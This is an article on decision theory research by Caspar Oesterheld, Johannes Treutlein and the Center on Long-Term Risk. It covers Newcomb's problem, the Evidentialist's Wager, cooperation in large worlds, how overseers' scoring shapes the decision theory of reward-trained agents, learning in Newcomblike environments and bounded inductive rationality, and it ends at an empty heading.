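# The decision theory research of Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and the Center on Long-Term Risk

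## Newcomb's problem and why it mattered to the Center on Long-Term Risk

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The usual rule is to take the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This rule doesn't settle whether an act should get credit for being a sign of a good outcome when it does nothing to bring that outcome about. Philosophers have disagreed about this for more than fifty years. Their disagreement centers on Newcomb-like problems, in which the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, or on something else correlated with that choice.

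Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein have written about these problems since at least 2017. Both have ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR, called the Foundational Research Institute until 2020), a research organisation concerned with conflict between AI systems and with risks of suffering on a very large scale. One or both of them wrote or co-wrote nine of the ten decision theory entries on CLR's *Publications* page. The page includes work that CLR's researchers did elsewhere, and several entries have outside co-authors. Oesterheld did a computer science PhD at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was also assistant director of the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab. According to the *Caspar Oesterheld* profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research on how models reason about questions whose answers nobody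 can verify. According to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* profile, Treutlein went through the programme in 2022, then started a PhD at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, and has worked on alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic since 2024.

### One box or two

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent sees two boxes, an opaque one and a transparent one containing $1,000. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already guessed which the agent will do, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing or left it empty if it predicted two-boxing. Suppose the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, and that the agent knows all of this.

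| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act a that maximises E[U | a], its expected utility U conditional on performing that act. One-boxing is evidence that the opaque box contains $1,000,000. If utility is measured in dollars and the predictor is 90% accurate, one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while two-boxing has an expected utility of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. An evidential agent therefore takes one box, and with these payoffs would do so for any predictor accuracy above 50.05%.

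Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges an act only by what it causes. The agent maximises E[U | do(a)], where do(a) means making act a happen, as opposed to learning that it happens. Everything the act does not cause is held fixed. The prediction has already been made, so the probability p that the opaque box is full is the same under either act. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

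The argument for two-boxing is short and hard to rebut. The opaque box already contains the million or it doesn't, and a friend who could see inside would tell you to take both boxes either way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good."

The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers leave with more money. Causal theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality, which is no reason to be irrational. They can grant that it would be sensible to cultivate a one-boxing disposition in advance, since the disposition would cause a favourable prediction, and still hold that two-boxing is rational once the boxes are on the table. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that higher earnings are very little reason to prefer a theory, because for almost any two theories someone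 can build a case in which one of them does better on average. He describes a case with choices spread over time in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

Predictors of this kind are rare, but a version of the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays this game against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Against an exact copy, cooperating is conclusive evidence of getting 3 and defecting of getting 1, so EDT recommends cooperating. CDT treats the copy's move as fixed and recommends defecting, which gains 1 point whatever the copy does. With these payoffs, an evidential agent also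 cooperates with an inexact copy if the chance that both make the same move is above two thirds.

### From twins to a large universe

This puzzle became a practical question at CLR's predecessor. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld combined the twin argument with a claim from physics that we probably live in a very large universe or multiverse. If so, there are probably distant beings who reason much as we do but want different things. We can never communicate with them, but if our choosing to respect their values is evidence that they choose to respect ours, then everyone involved is in something like a twin prisoner's dilemma.

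This would interest only people who care about what happens beyond their own surroundings. It interests altruists because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* points out, many ethical theories attach no importance to distance, since suffering is bad for the sufferer wherever it happens. ("MSR" stands for multiverse-wide superrationality, the earlier name for what is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.) The consequences could be quite large. Oesterheld argued, for example, that campaigning for one's own moral views may achieve less than it seems to, since it is evidence that others elsewhere are campaigning for theirs.

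All of this depends on EDT or something close to it. Most decision theorists who take a side favour CDT, so why should they care about it?

### The Evidentialist's Wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably right should still mostly act as EDT recommends. William MacAskill came up with the central argument, and Aron Vallinder led the writing. Their three co-authors, Oesterheld, Treutlein and Carl Shulman, had each found the argument independently. The 2019 working-paper version lists Oesterheld at Duke University and Treutlein at TU Berlin.

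The argument begins with hedging between CDT and EDT. Suppose CDT favours one act by 1 unit of value, EDT favours the other by G units, and you give CDT a 90% chance of being right and EDT 10%. If you weigh the theories by your confidence in them, acting on EDT has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1, and acting on CDT has an expected loss of 0.1 × G. Acting on EDT is therefore better once G exceeds 9.

MacAskill and colleagues use variants of Newcomb's problem to argue that people unsure which theory of rationality is correct should hedge between theories, rather than simply do what the correct one directs. In one variant, the transparent box contains $980,000, the opaque box may contain $1,000,000, and the predictor is 99% reliable. Both acts are worth $990,000 under EDT, while two-boxing is ahead by $980,000 under CDT. Even someone 90% confident in EDT has nothing to lose by two-boxing and should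 surely do it. If the transparent box is empty instead, the two acts are equally good under CDT, while one-boxing is ahead by $980,000 under EDT. Someone 90% confident in CDT should therefore one-box, and neither theory alone yields both answers.

They also imagine being offered, for $5, a book from the year 10,000 that sets out the correct decision theory with arguments that convince everyone. Lives depend on your choice. By EDT, one-boxing is better without first paying the $5, and by CDT, the same is true of two-boxing, yet refusing to buy the book looks reckless.

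These cases are persuasive, but MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that a problem remains. Someone unsure between decision theories should presumably also be unsure about the rule for combining them, about the rule for choosing that rule, and so on. They do not solve this regress. They assume that some solution exists and conclude only that if you ought to hedge, you should generally act in line with EDT.

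In an example called Moral Newcomb, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. The predictor is 99% reliable. Under EDT, one-boxing saves 9.9 lives in expectation and two-boxing saves 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing saves exactly one more life than one-boxing. With a 10% credence in EDT, the 8.8-life difference is just short of the 9 needed to favor one-boxing.

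If you one-box, that is evidence that people like you facing similar choices in distant places one-box too, and an altruist values the lives they save as much as lives saved nearby. Under EDT, the stakes therefore grow with every correlated agent, but under CDT they stay the same because your choice causes nothing in those places.

The correlations can be weak. Someone with only 1% credence in EDT needs EDT's stakes to reach 99 lives. Their own choice supplies 8.8, so correlated agents must supply the other 90.2. If one-boxing raises the probability that each similar agent one-boxes by one percentage point, each adds 0.088 lives, and 1,025 of them are enough. For comparison, MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. At 10% credence in EDT, three agents with the same weak correlation would be enough.

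### Do the stakes compare?

The arithmetic assumes that a life counts the same under EDT as under CDT. Such comparisons are hard in moral philosophy. If you are torn between a theory on which only outcomes matter and a theory of absolute duties, neither theory provides a way to convert its values into the other's. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT both average the value of outcomes and differ only in which probabilities they use. The agent's values come from somewhere else, such as her ethics, and don't change when she changes her mind about causation.

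That seems right, but a sceptic can still object that the choice of scale biases the comparison. Total utilitarianism ranks worlds by the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarianism ranks them by the mean. If we put the two on one scale by making them agree about a world with one inhabitant, then in a world of n people an extra unit of welfare for everyone counts n times as much on the total view. The average view therefore has little influence when n is large. Perhaps a shared value function puts CDT at a similar disadvantage.

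MacAskill and colleagues reply with a case in which correlation shrinks EDT's stakes. A donor can win $10,000 for charity from one box and perhaps $20,000 from the other, with a 99% reliable predictor. The donor's evil twin faces the same choice for half the money, will choose identically, and will give his winnings to an anti-charity that cancels the good done, dollar for dollar. CDT favors two-boxing by $10,000 with or without the twin. EDT favors one-boxing by $9,600 without the twin and $4,800 with him. Since $9,600 is already less than $10,000, adding the twin doesn't change which theory has the higher stakes. It would if the uncertain box could hold $30,000, because EDT's margin would then fall from $19,400 to $9,700, just below CDT's.

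So the scale does not guarantee EDT's victory in the way the one-person world guarantees the total view's. The result depends on beliefs about who else exists, and the paper is less convincing about those. It argues that with so many correlated agents, it would be a striking coincidence if the good and evil twins balanced out. But an imbalance does not help someone who cannot tell which kind of twin is more common. If you expect as many evil twins as good ones, your one-boxing is no evidence that the distant world goes well, and only the contents of the boxes in front of you are at stake.

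The best available reply starts from your own case. You are an example of an agent with your reasoning and your values, and you know of no agent with your reasoning and the opposite values. MacAskill and colleagues make the same inductive point about agents who reliably choose the opposite of what you choose. Unless you have some reason to think you are special, you should expect more agents to choose as you do than to choose the opposite. This is probably enough to break the tie, but nobody knows by how much.

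There is also a published case for giving EDT very little credence. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, accused EDT of recommending that people manage the news, like an ostrich with its head in the sand. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) argues that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, since other theories reach the same verdict there. One is functional decision theory, on which an agent chooses as though settling what its decision procedure does wherever that procedure runs. MacAskill and colleagues note that the Wager needs only a theory that sometimes disagrees with CDT and is sensitive to correlations between decision-makers. Functional decision theory meets both conditions, so someone persuaded by the ostrich objection can reject EDT and still face the Wager.

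If the universe is infinite, as several leading cosmological theories imply, the totals on both sides are infinite and simple addition fails. MacAskill and colleagues instead use a principle that compares two acts within larger and larger regions around the agent, and ranks one above the other if it has higher expected value in every region beyond some size. On this principle, EDT's stakes grow without limit while CDT's stay fixed, so any non-zero credence in EDT is enough. A drawback is that the principle can rank two worlds differently because the same people, equally well off, are in different places. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that those who want to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds will probably end up with a view that supports the Wager. Some readers may also see a conclusion that holds at any non-zero credence as a reason to distrust hedging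 between the two theories.

### What the cooperators would agree on

An altruist who accepts all this and sets out to cooperate with distant strangers cannot ask them what to do, and "take their values into account" is too vague to guide her. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, first written in 2018, Treutlein (2023) treats the question of what she should do as a bargaining problem. The problem consists of a set of players, the combinations of payoffs they can jointly produce, and a disagreement point, which is what everyone gets if there is no deal. The players do not actually bargain. The idea is that similar minds might each arrive alone at the same solution if it rests on simple, plausible axioms.

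One of his examples has Alice with 10 units of a resource and Bob with 5. Either can spend on Alice's goals, where each unit yields one unit of utility, or on Bob's, where returns diminish and x units from one spender yield √(2x). If each spends only on their own goals, Alice gets 10 units of utility and Bob about 3.16. If each instead spends 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11.3 and Bob about 3.85. Both gain because the first units each person spends on Bob's goals add the most to his utility.

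This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. Treutlein thinks it is a plausible outcome for cooperators to converge on. He finds one of the axioms that single it out very appealing: if some players' payoffs stay fixed and the others renegotiate, the others should agree on the same payoffs as before.

His central theorem gives conditions under which a compromise is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. The theorem assumes that each player's utility is a sum of separate contributions from every player, which is natural when the players live in regions that cannot affect one another. The compromise is Pareto optimal if all players maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with every weight positive. If two players use different weights, and the boundaries of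 what each can produce are smooth, it is not Pareto optimal.

For example, suppose Alice can give up 1 unit of her own utility to produce 2 for Bob, while Bob can convert his utility into Alice's one for one. If Alice gives up 1 unit and Bob gives up 1.5, each ends up 0.5 ahead. Whenever the rates of exchange differ, both can gain from a trade like this, and equal weights remove that possibility.

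The theorem does not determine the weights. Oesterheld had suggested scaling each utility function by its variance, so that nobody gains influence by having preferences on a bigger numerical scale. Treutlein's counterexample has two players who each start with a utility of 0. Player 1 can take an act that lowers player 1's utility by one and raises player 2's by three. Player 2's only alternative act makes both of them worse off. The two variances are equal, so the rule amounts to maximising the plain sum, and player 1 has to make the sacrifice for nothing in return. A rational player would not join such a scheme, so Treutlein prefers to pick the compromise outcome directly and then derive the weights from it.

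To examine whether evidential agents would stick to the compromise, Treutlein adapts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium. This is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each player's action has the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one example. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if it is better for some players and worse for none than an ordinary equilibrium, in which players treat each other's choices as independent of their own. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium if its disagreement point is an ordinary equilibrium. Many other outcomes are too, so the theorem shows that cooperation is possible but not which form it takes.

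Uncertainty about the other agents reduces the gains from compromise. In a large universe, an agent's local actions contribute little to the total value it gets, which depends mainly on whether agents who share its values also compromise and whether others compromise in return. An agent who thinks three quarters of the population shares its values and one quarter holds the rival values needs more than 3 units from each rival for every unit that each agent on its own side gives up. In Treutlein's two-group model with square-root returns to resources, the gains fall roughly with the square of the probability assigned to the other group, so halving that probability leaves about a quarter of the gain. The gains fall more slowly with logarithmic returns.

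Some problems remain unsolved. A subgroup can sometimes do better by abandoning the Nash compromise for its own deal. Nobody has settled what the disagreement point should be among agents who never negotiate. The model has finitely many agents, but a universe big enough for the idea is most likely infinite, and the main results exclude people who care about average happiness across the multiverse. Perhaps the most serious problem is that an agent cannot first work out what its choice indicates about others and then choose, because the others are working out the same thing about it. Max Daniel, commenting on a draft, connected this to his own doubts that the idea has practical implications for humans. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of evidential cooperation states that the topic is not currently a research priority.

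Treutlein argues that if the gains from this sort of cooperation are vast, it becomes more important that advanced AI systems reason about decision theory as humans would on reflection. He also cautions that efforts to promote such cooperation could worsen other risks from AI. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding their behavior, and it is not obvious which decision theory, if any, an agent learns that way.

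## Which decision theory a reward-maximising agent follows

Reinforcement learning uses a numerical reward to train an agent to choose actions that score well. A person or program computes that reward, and must estimate an action's results when they are hard to observe. That estimate can follow EDT or CDT, and so can the agent's own reasoning about which action will score best. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) works out whether the decision theory used in the estimate or the one used by the agent determines what the agent does. Oesterheld listed his affiliations as the Foundational Research Institute and Duke University.

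### The agent and its overseer

An approval-directed agent takes the action it expects an overseer, which can be a person or a reward function, to score highest. In Oesterheld's model, the overseer knows everything the agent knows. It sees the action a, may also make an observation o of the world, and then scores the action by the expected utility of the world as it now stands. An EDT overseer computes E[U | a, o], and a CDT overseer computes E[U | do(a), o].

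Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the winnings go into an investment that the overseer never sees. The overseer can then base its score only on the agent's action. An EDT overseer scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. A CDT overseer who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty scores one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. The agent wants the higher score, so it one-boxes for the EDT overseer and two-boxes for the CDT overseer. The agent's own decision theory makes no difference. Its action is linked to the score only by causing it, so an EDT agent and a CDT agent expect the same score from each action.

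If the overseer counts the money before giving a score, it has nothing left to estimate, so a CDT overseer and an EDT overseer give the same score for the same amount. The agent's choice then depends on how the agent predicts the amount. An EDT agent expects more money from one-boxing and a CDT agent expects more from two-boxing, so each follows its own decision theory.

The table gives the decision theory that the agent's behaviour matches in each case.

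| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | EDT | EDT | EDT |
| EDT | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| CDT | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| CDT | CDT | CDT | CDT |

The overseer may know more than the agent, for example about what the designers value, so the agent can't always work out its exact score in advance. The overseer's extra knowledge doesn't change which act looks best to the agent. By the law of total expectation, the average of the estimates you might hold after learning something, weighted by their probabilities, equals the estimate you hold now. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the designers value each dollar at one unit or at three. An EDT overseer who knows the answer, but can't see the payoff, will score one-boxing at 900,000 or 2,700,000. The agent expects 1,800,000, the same as if it valued each dollar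 at two units and calculated the score itself.

A CDT overseer has to choose between scoring the agent accurately and getting it to take both boxes. Once the agent has taken both boxes, causal and evidential theorists agree that the opaque box is probably empty, so $501,000 is a poor estimate of the agent's winnings. But if the overseer gives accurate scores based on the action, the agent will one-box, which the overseer considers a mistake. Oesterheld suggests that such an overseer might prefer that the agent take both boxes, even if the scores are then inaccurate.

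Oesterheld's advice to designers follows from the table. If they want the overseer to determine which decision theory the agent follows, it should give its score before making any new observation of the world. This makes the scores less accurate. An EDT overseer that can't look in the box will give a one-boxer $900,000 even when the box was empty, and this noise may slow learning. If the overseer is to use both the action and its own observations, Oesterheld advises giving the agent and the overseer the same decision theory.

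The right-hand column applies to the cooperation with distant strangers that interested CLR. An overseer cannot check what correlated agents did in another part of the universe, so it can only estimate their behaviour from the agent's action. On this model, whether a trained agent cooperates with those agents depends on how its overseer reasons.

The model covers only single choices, though a choice may be a whole plan, and it assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and is known to follow EDT or CDT. It leaves out non-causal dependences, such as the one between the two copies of a program in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which must give the same output. Oesterheld expects his results to extend to these dependences but does not prove it. The biggest gap is that real reinforcement learners have to learn from experience which actions score well and are not given a decision theory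 to follow.

### Repeating what has worked

A learner can avoid the dispute about counterfactuals by using only the rewards that followed its past choices, which it observes, unlike what it would have won by choosing differently. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) considers a learner that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that high rewards have followed, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. He shows that this rule results in EDT, and describes the proof as trivial.

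As a learner plays many rounds of Newcomb's problem, its average recorded winnings from each act approach the expected utility that EDT assigns to that act. The record doesn't include the extra $1,000 that a causal theorist says the learner gives up each time it one-boxes, so that money gives it no reason to switch to two-boxing.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, already observed similar behaviour in a standard algorithm. In their simulation, a robot must decide whether to repair one of two leaking oil wells. If it repairs, it loses 2,000 when the other party also repairs and 4,000 when the other party doesn't. If it refuses, it loses 1,000 when the other party repairs and 3,000 when the other party doesn't. The robot therefore loses 1,000 less by refusing, whatever the other party does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.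 But the other party's choice matches the robot's with a fixed probability. If that probability is 90%, the robot loses 2,200 on average by repairing and 2,800 by refusing.

The robot used SARSA, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action. Meyer and colleagues ran it 50 times, for 10,000 rounds each, at various probabilities of a match. The robot learned to repair when a match was very likely and to refuse when one was very unlikely. Near 75%, where the two actions earned the same reward on average, it chose more or less at random.

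### When the predictor knows only the policy

In these examples the prediction correlates with the action itself. A robot that usually repairs but refuses on a whim will probably find that the other party has refused too. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a different case, in which other parties know the agent's policy (the rule, possibly random, by which it picks actions) but not which action it will pick. James Bell was at the Alan Turing Institute, Oesterheld at Duke and Joar Skalse at Oxford, and Linda Linsefors was independent. The Foundational Research Institute supported the project.

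They give the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its makers test careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, and other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is. In the tests, careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the extra travel time. But once the makers deploy a fleet of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of these cars. Journeys get longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The tests measured the value of careful actions among drivers who did not expect a careful policy.

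Reinforcement learning researchers usually model the world as a Markov decision process, in which rewards and the next state depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they may also depend directly on the policy. Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem works like this. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, independently of what the agent then does. A full box holds 10 and the transparent box holds 5. One-boxing therefore pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 5 + 10p. The policy as a whole earns

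p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

Always one-boxing is the best policy and earns 10. But at every value of p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing.

A value-based learner in this problem estimates the reward from each action, updates the estimate after each try, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. If it starts at p = 0.5, one-boxing yields a reward of 5 and two-boxing yields 10, so it learns to two-box more. By the time p has fallen to 0.1, one-boxing yields 1 and two-boxing yields 6. Two-boxing more often lowers the reward from both actions, but two-boxing always stays 5 ahead. If the learner keeps exploring, it can settle only on always two-boxing, which yields 5.

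This seems to contradict the 2018 note, but the set-ups differ in two ways. One is whether the predictor predicts the agent's action or knows only its policy. If a committed one-boxer takes both boxes on a whim, a predictor that is 90% accurate about actions will usually have left the opaque box empty, but a predictor that knows only the policy will have filled it, and the agent gets 15. In the second case, once the policy is known, the action gives no further evidence about what is in the box, so even an evidential agent that knew its own policy would prefer to two-box.

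The other difference is what the learner assigns values to. The learners in the 2021 paper choose policies but assign values only to actions. As Bell and colleagues point out, earlier work on learning in these problems, including the 2018 note, mostly has the learner assign values to policies or to whatever it chooses. A learner that tried "always one-box" and "always two-box" for long stretches and compared the totals would get 10 for the first and 5 for the second, so it would one-box.

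Bell and colleagues think that predicting policies is more realistic for AI, because a program can use pseudo-random numbers that others can't predict, while anyone with its source code may be able to work out the probabilities of its actions. This is reasonable for an outside predictor, but less convincing for two copies that share a random seed as well as code. They would take the same action every time, so each one's choice would again be evidence about the other's.

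### Ratifiable policies

The learner ends up two-boxing because, as Bell and colleagues show, a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it takes only actions that are best given that the agent is following that policy. Philosophers had already debated whether rational choices must pass a similar test.

Their theorem requires that the learner in the long run almost always takes an action whose estimated value is the highest or very close to it, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the policy does converge, it converges to a ratifiable one, at least in the states the learner keeps visiting. This is because the estimates would eventually show that an inferior action was inferior, leading the learner to abandon it, and exploration would reveal any better action it had neglected. The standard algorithms Q-learning, SARSA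 and Expected SARSA meet the accuracy condition when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, provided that the learner stores a separate estimate for each action, never stops exploring and uses suitable learning rates.

A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker restriction. All the actions it still takes must be equally good, but it may overlook better ones. Always one-boxing meets this restriction, so a learner could settle on it if it stopped trying two-boxing after a run of bad luck.

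Ratifiable policies can perform very badly. Bell and colleagues describe a problem in which the first of two actions always gives 1 more reward than the second, but the reward for both is reduced by 100(x − ½)², where x is the probability of taking the first action. The best policy takes the first action 50.5% of the time and has an expected reward of about 0.5. The only ratifiable policy always takes the first action and gets a reward of −24.

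In a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, if each twin draws its action separately, the only ratifiable policy is to defect. With the payoffs used earlier, a value-based learner that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on defecting, which earns each twin 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

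Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. Without continuity, there may be none, as in a variant of the Death in Damascus problem. Death will visit either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and you die if you are in the same city. Suppose Death goes to whichever city you are more likely to choose, with ties going to Damascus. Every policy then gives some probability to the city Death visits, although the other city is strictly better, so no policy is ratifiable.

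### Learners that never settle

Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may not reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent does, and the agent gets a reward of 10 if it survives. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, which gives an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner chooses the city it currently rates highest except for a small fraction ε of the time, so it can never give the two cities equal probability, and it never converges. If it chooses the other city 1% of the time, its average reward is only about 0.2 per round.

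A softmax learner can mix actions more flexibly. It favours actions with higher estimated value, and a "temperature" sets how strongly. At high temperatures it chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the action with the highest estimate. But softmax learners can fail too. Bell and colleagues construct a three-action "Repellor Problem" whose only ratifiable policy gives each action equal probability. Near that policy, the rewards push the learner further away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges on this problem if it explores forever, its temperature falls toward zero and it uses the same learning rate for every action.

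In other problems, convergence depends on the speed of cooling. Bell and colleagues tested this on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, where meeting Death in Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the average reward is 10 − 5a in Aleppo and 10a in Damascus. These are equal when a = 2/3, so the only ratifiable policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time and Damascus one third. It is also the best policy, with an average reward of about 6.7.

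The temperature in round n was n^−α, so a larger α means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran the learner 20,000 times at each of several values of α, and 510,000 times at each value on a finer grid between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as converged if, after 5,000 rounds, the learner's estimated value for Aleppo was at least 5.5. (Always going to Aleppo would earn only 5.) The learner converged reliably when cooling was slow enough, and the plot of convergence rate against α had a consistent kink at α = 0.5.

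They do not explain the kink. One plausible explanation, if the estimates are running averages, is that the temperature falls faster than the random error in the estimates. The error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^−0.5. When the temperature falls faster than that, small errors become large relative to it, and the learner shifts sharply toward one city instead of holding a steady mixture.

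Bell and colleagues have only experimental evidence for their last example, loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. In this game, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. They conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge to a policy in this game, and that ε-greedy learners don't even settle into playing each move a fixed share of the time. In five runs with 1% exploration, the learners kept switching their favourite move, and the cycles kept getting longer.

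In this game the learner does much better by failing to converge, although convergence would make it more predictable. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which loses 3 per round on average. An ε-greedy learner with 1% exploration loses about 0.09 per round, because at any moment both sides nearly always play the same move and draw.

Bell and colleagues prove some limits on what ε-greedy learners can do in single-state problems. If such a learner takes each of several actions a stable share of the time, then always taking any one of them must give the same reward. Whenever the learner is mostly taking one of these actions, some other action must also look at least as good, or the learner would never switch. Both conditions hold in the original Death in Damascus, where always choosing either city gives a reward of 0 and the other city would then give 10.

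### Learning the value of a policy

A separate line of research draws a similar distinction between stable policies and the best ones. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) defines a performatively stable policy as one that is optimal in the environment it brings about, which is close to being ratifiable. The paper shows that repeatedly optimising against the latest environment converges to a stable policy if the environment does not react too sharply to changes in the policy and the objective includes an extra term that smooths the problem.

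Without such limits, there may be no single stable policy. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore lets the learner pick at random from a collection of policies. He proves that an algorithm can always find a locally stable collection, however abruptly the environment reacts. Local stability weights improvements at a state in proportion to how often the current policies visit it, so it can miss a better plan that leads elsewhere. He also gives an example in which every collection is worse, by at least a fixed amount, than some alternative policy tested in the same environments. Stability also doesn't guarantee high reward, since always two-boxing in Bell and colleagues' problem is stable.

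To find the best policy, a learner must account for how the environment will react to each policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares whole policies, including random ones. In a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one, the agent one-boxed whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy. It also found the best policy in Asymmetric Death in Damascus. The experiment confirms that evaluating policies gives the right answer, but it does not show how an agent would learn the values, because the researchers gave the agent the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy.

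Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns by trying slightly different policies, observing how much reward each gets once the environment has reacted, and shifting toward those that get more. They prove that it reaches the best policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment reacts smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and the objective includes a large enough bonus for acting randomly.

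In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, making that bonus large enough to satisfy Chen and Huang's condition would, by a rough calculation, make it best to one-box only slightly more than half the time. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and with a small bonus the same method should get much closer to always one-boxing. The method would still have to try each policy for long enough to see how the predictor responds, which is easy in a simulation but could be slow and expensive with a fleet of cars.

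## Boundedly rational inductive agents

The learners discussed so far face the same problem repeatedly, so they can average the rewards that followed each action. Most decisions don't repeat exactly, and finding the best option may take more computation than an agent has available. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard of rationality for agents facing such decisions. Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Demski was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI safety.

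In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and gets a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximise the reward for that round alone. It never finds out what rewards the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is any fact about this.

### Two problems for Bayesian decision theory

A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, updates them on evidence and takes the option with the highest expected utility. The theory also assumes the agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it knows. Suppose one option pays the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. Bayesian theory recommends calculating the digit and betting on it if it is 1, but probably no real computer could do the calculation. If the agent can't predict the digit better than chance, taking the 0.6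 seems rational, and Oesterheld and colleagues want a theory that supports this choice.

The other problem is that the assumption can lead to contradictions when a payoff depends on the agent's own choice. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, picks A, and otherwise pays 0. A deterministic agent that knows everything knows which option it will pick. If it will pick A, B pays 1, so it should pick B; if it will pick B, B pays 0, so it should pick A. So no such agent can follow the Bayesian recommendation. The example is deliberately artificial, but the same circularity can arise when two players try to predict and outwit each other.

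No theory could give an agent the right odds for every mathematical question it can't answer. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore require only that the agent learn to choose well in the long run, though it may bet badly on digits of π at first.

### Promises and tests

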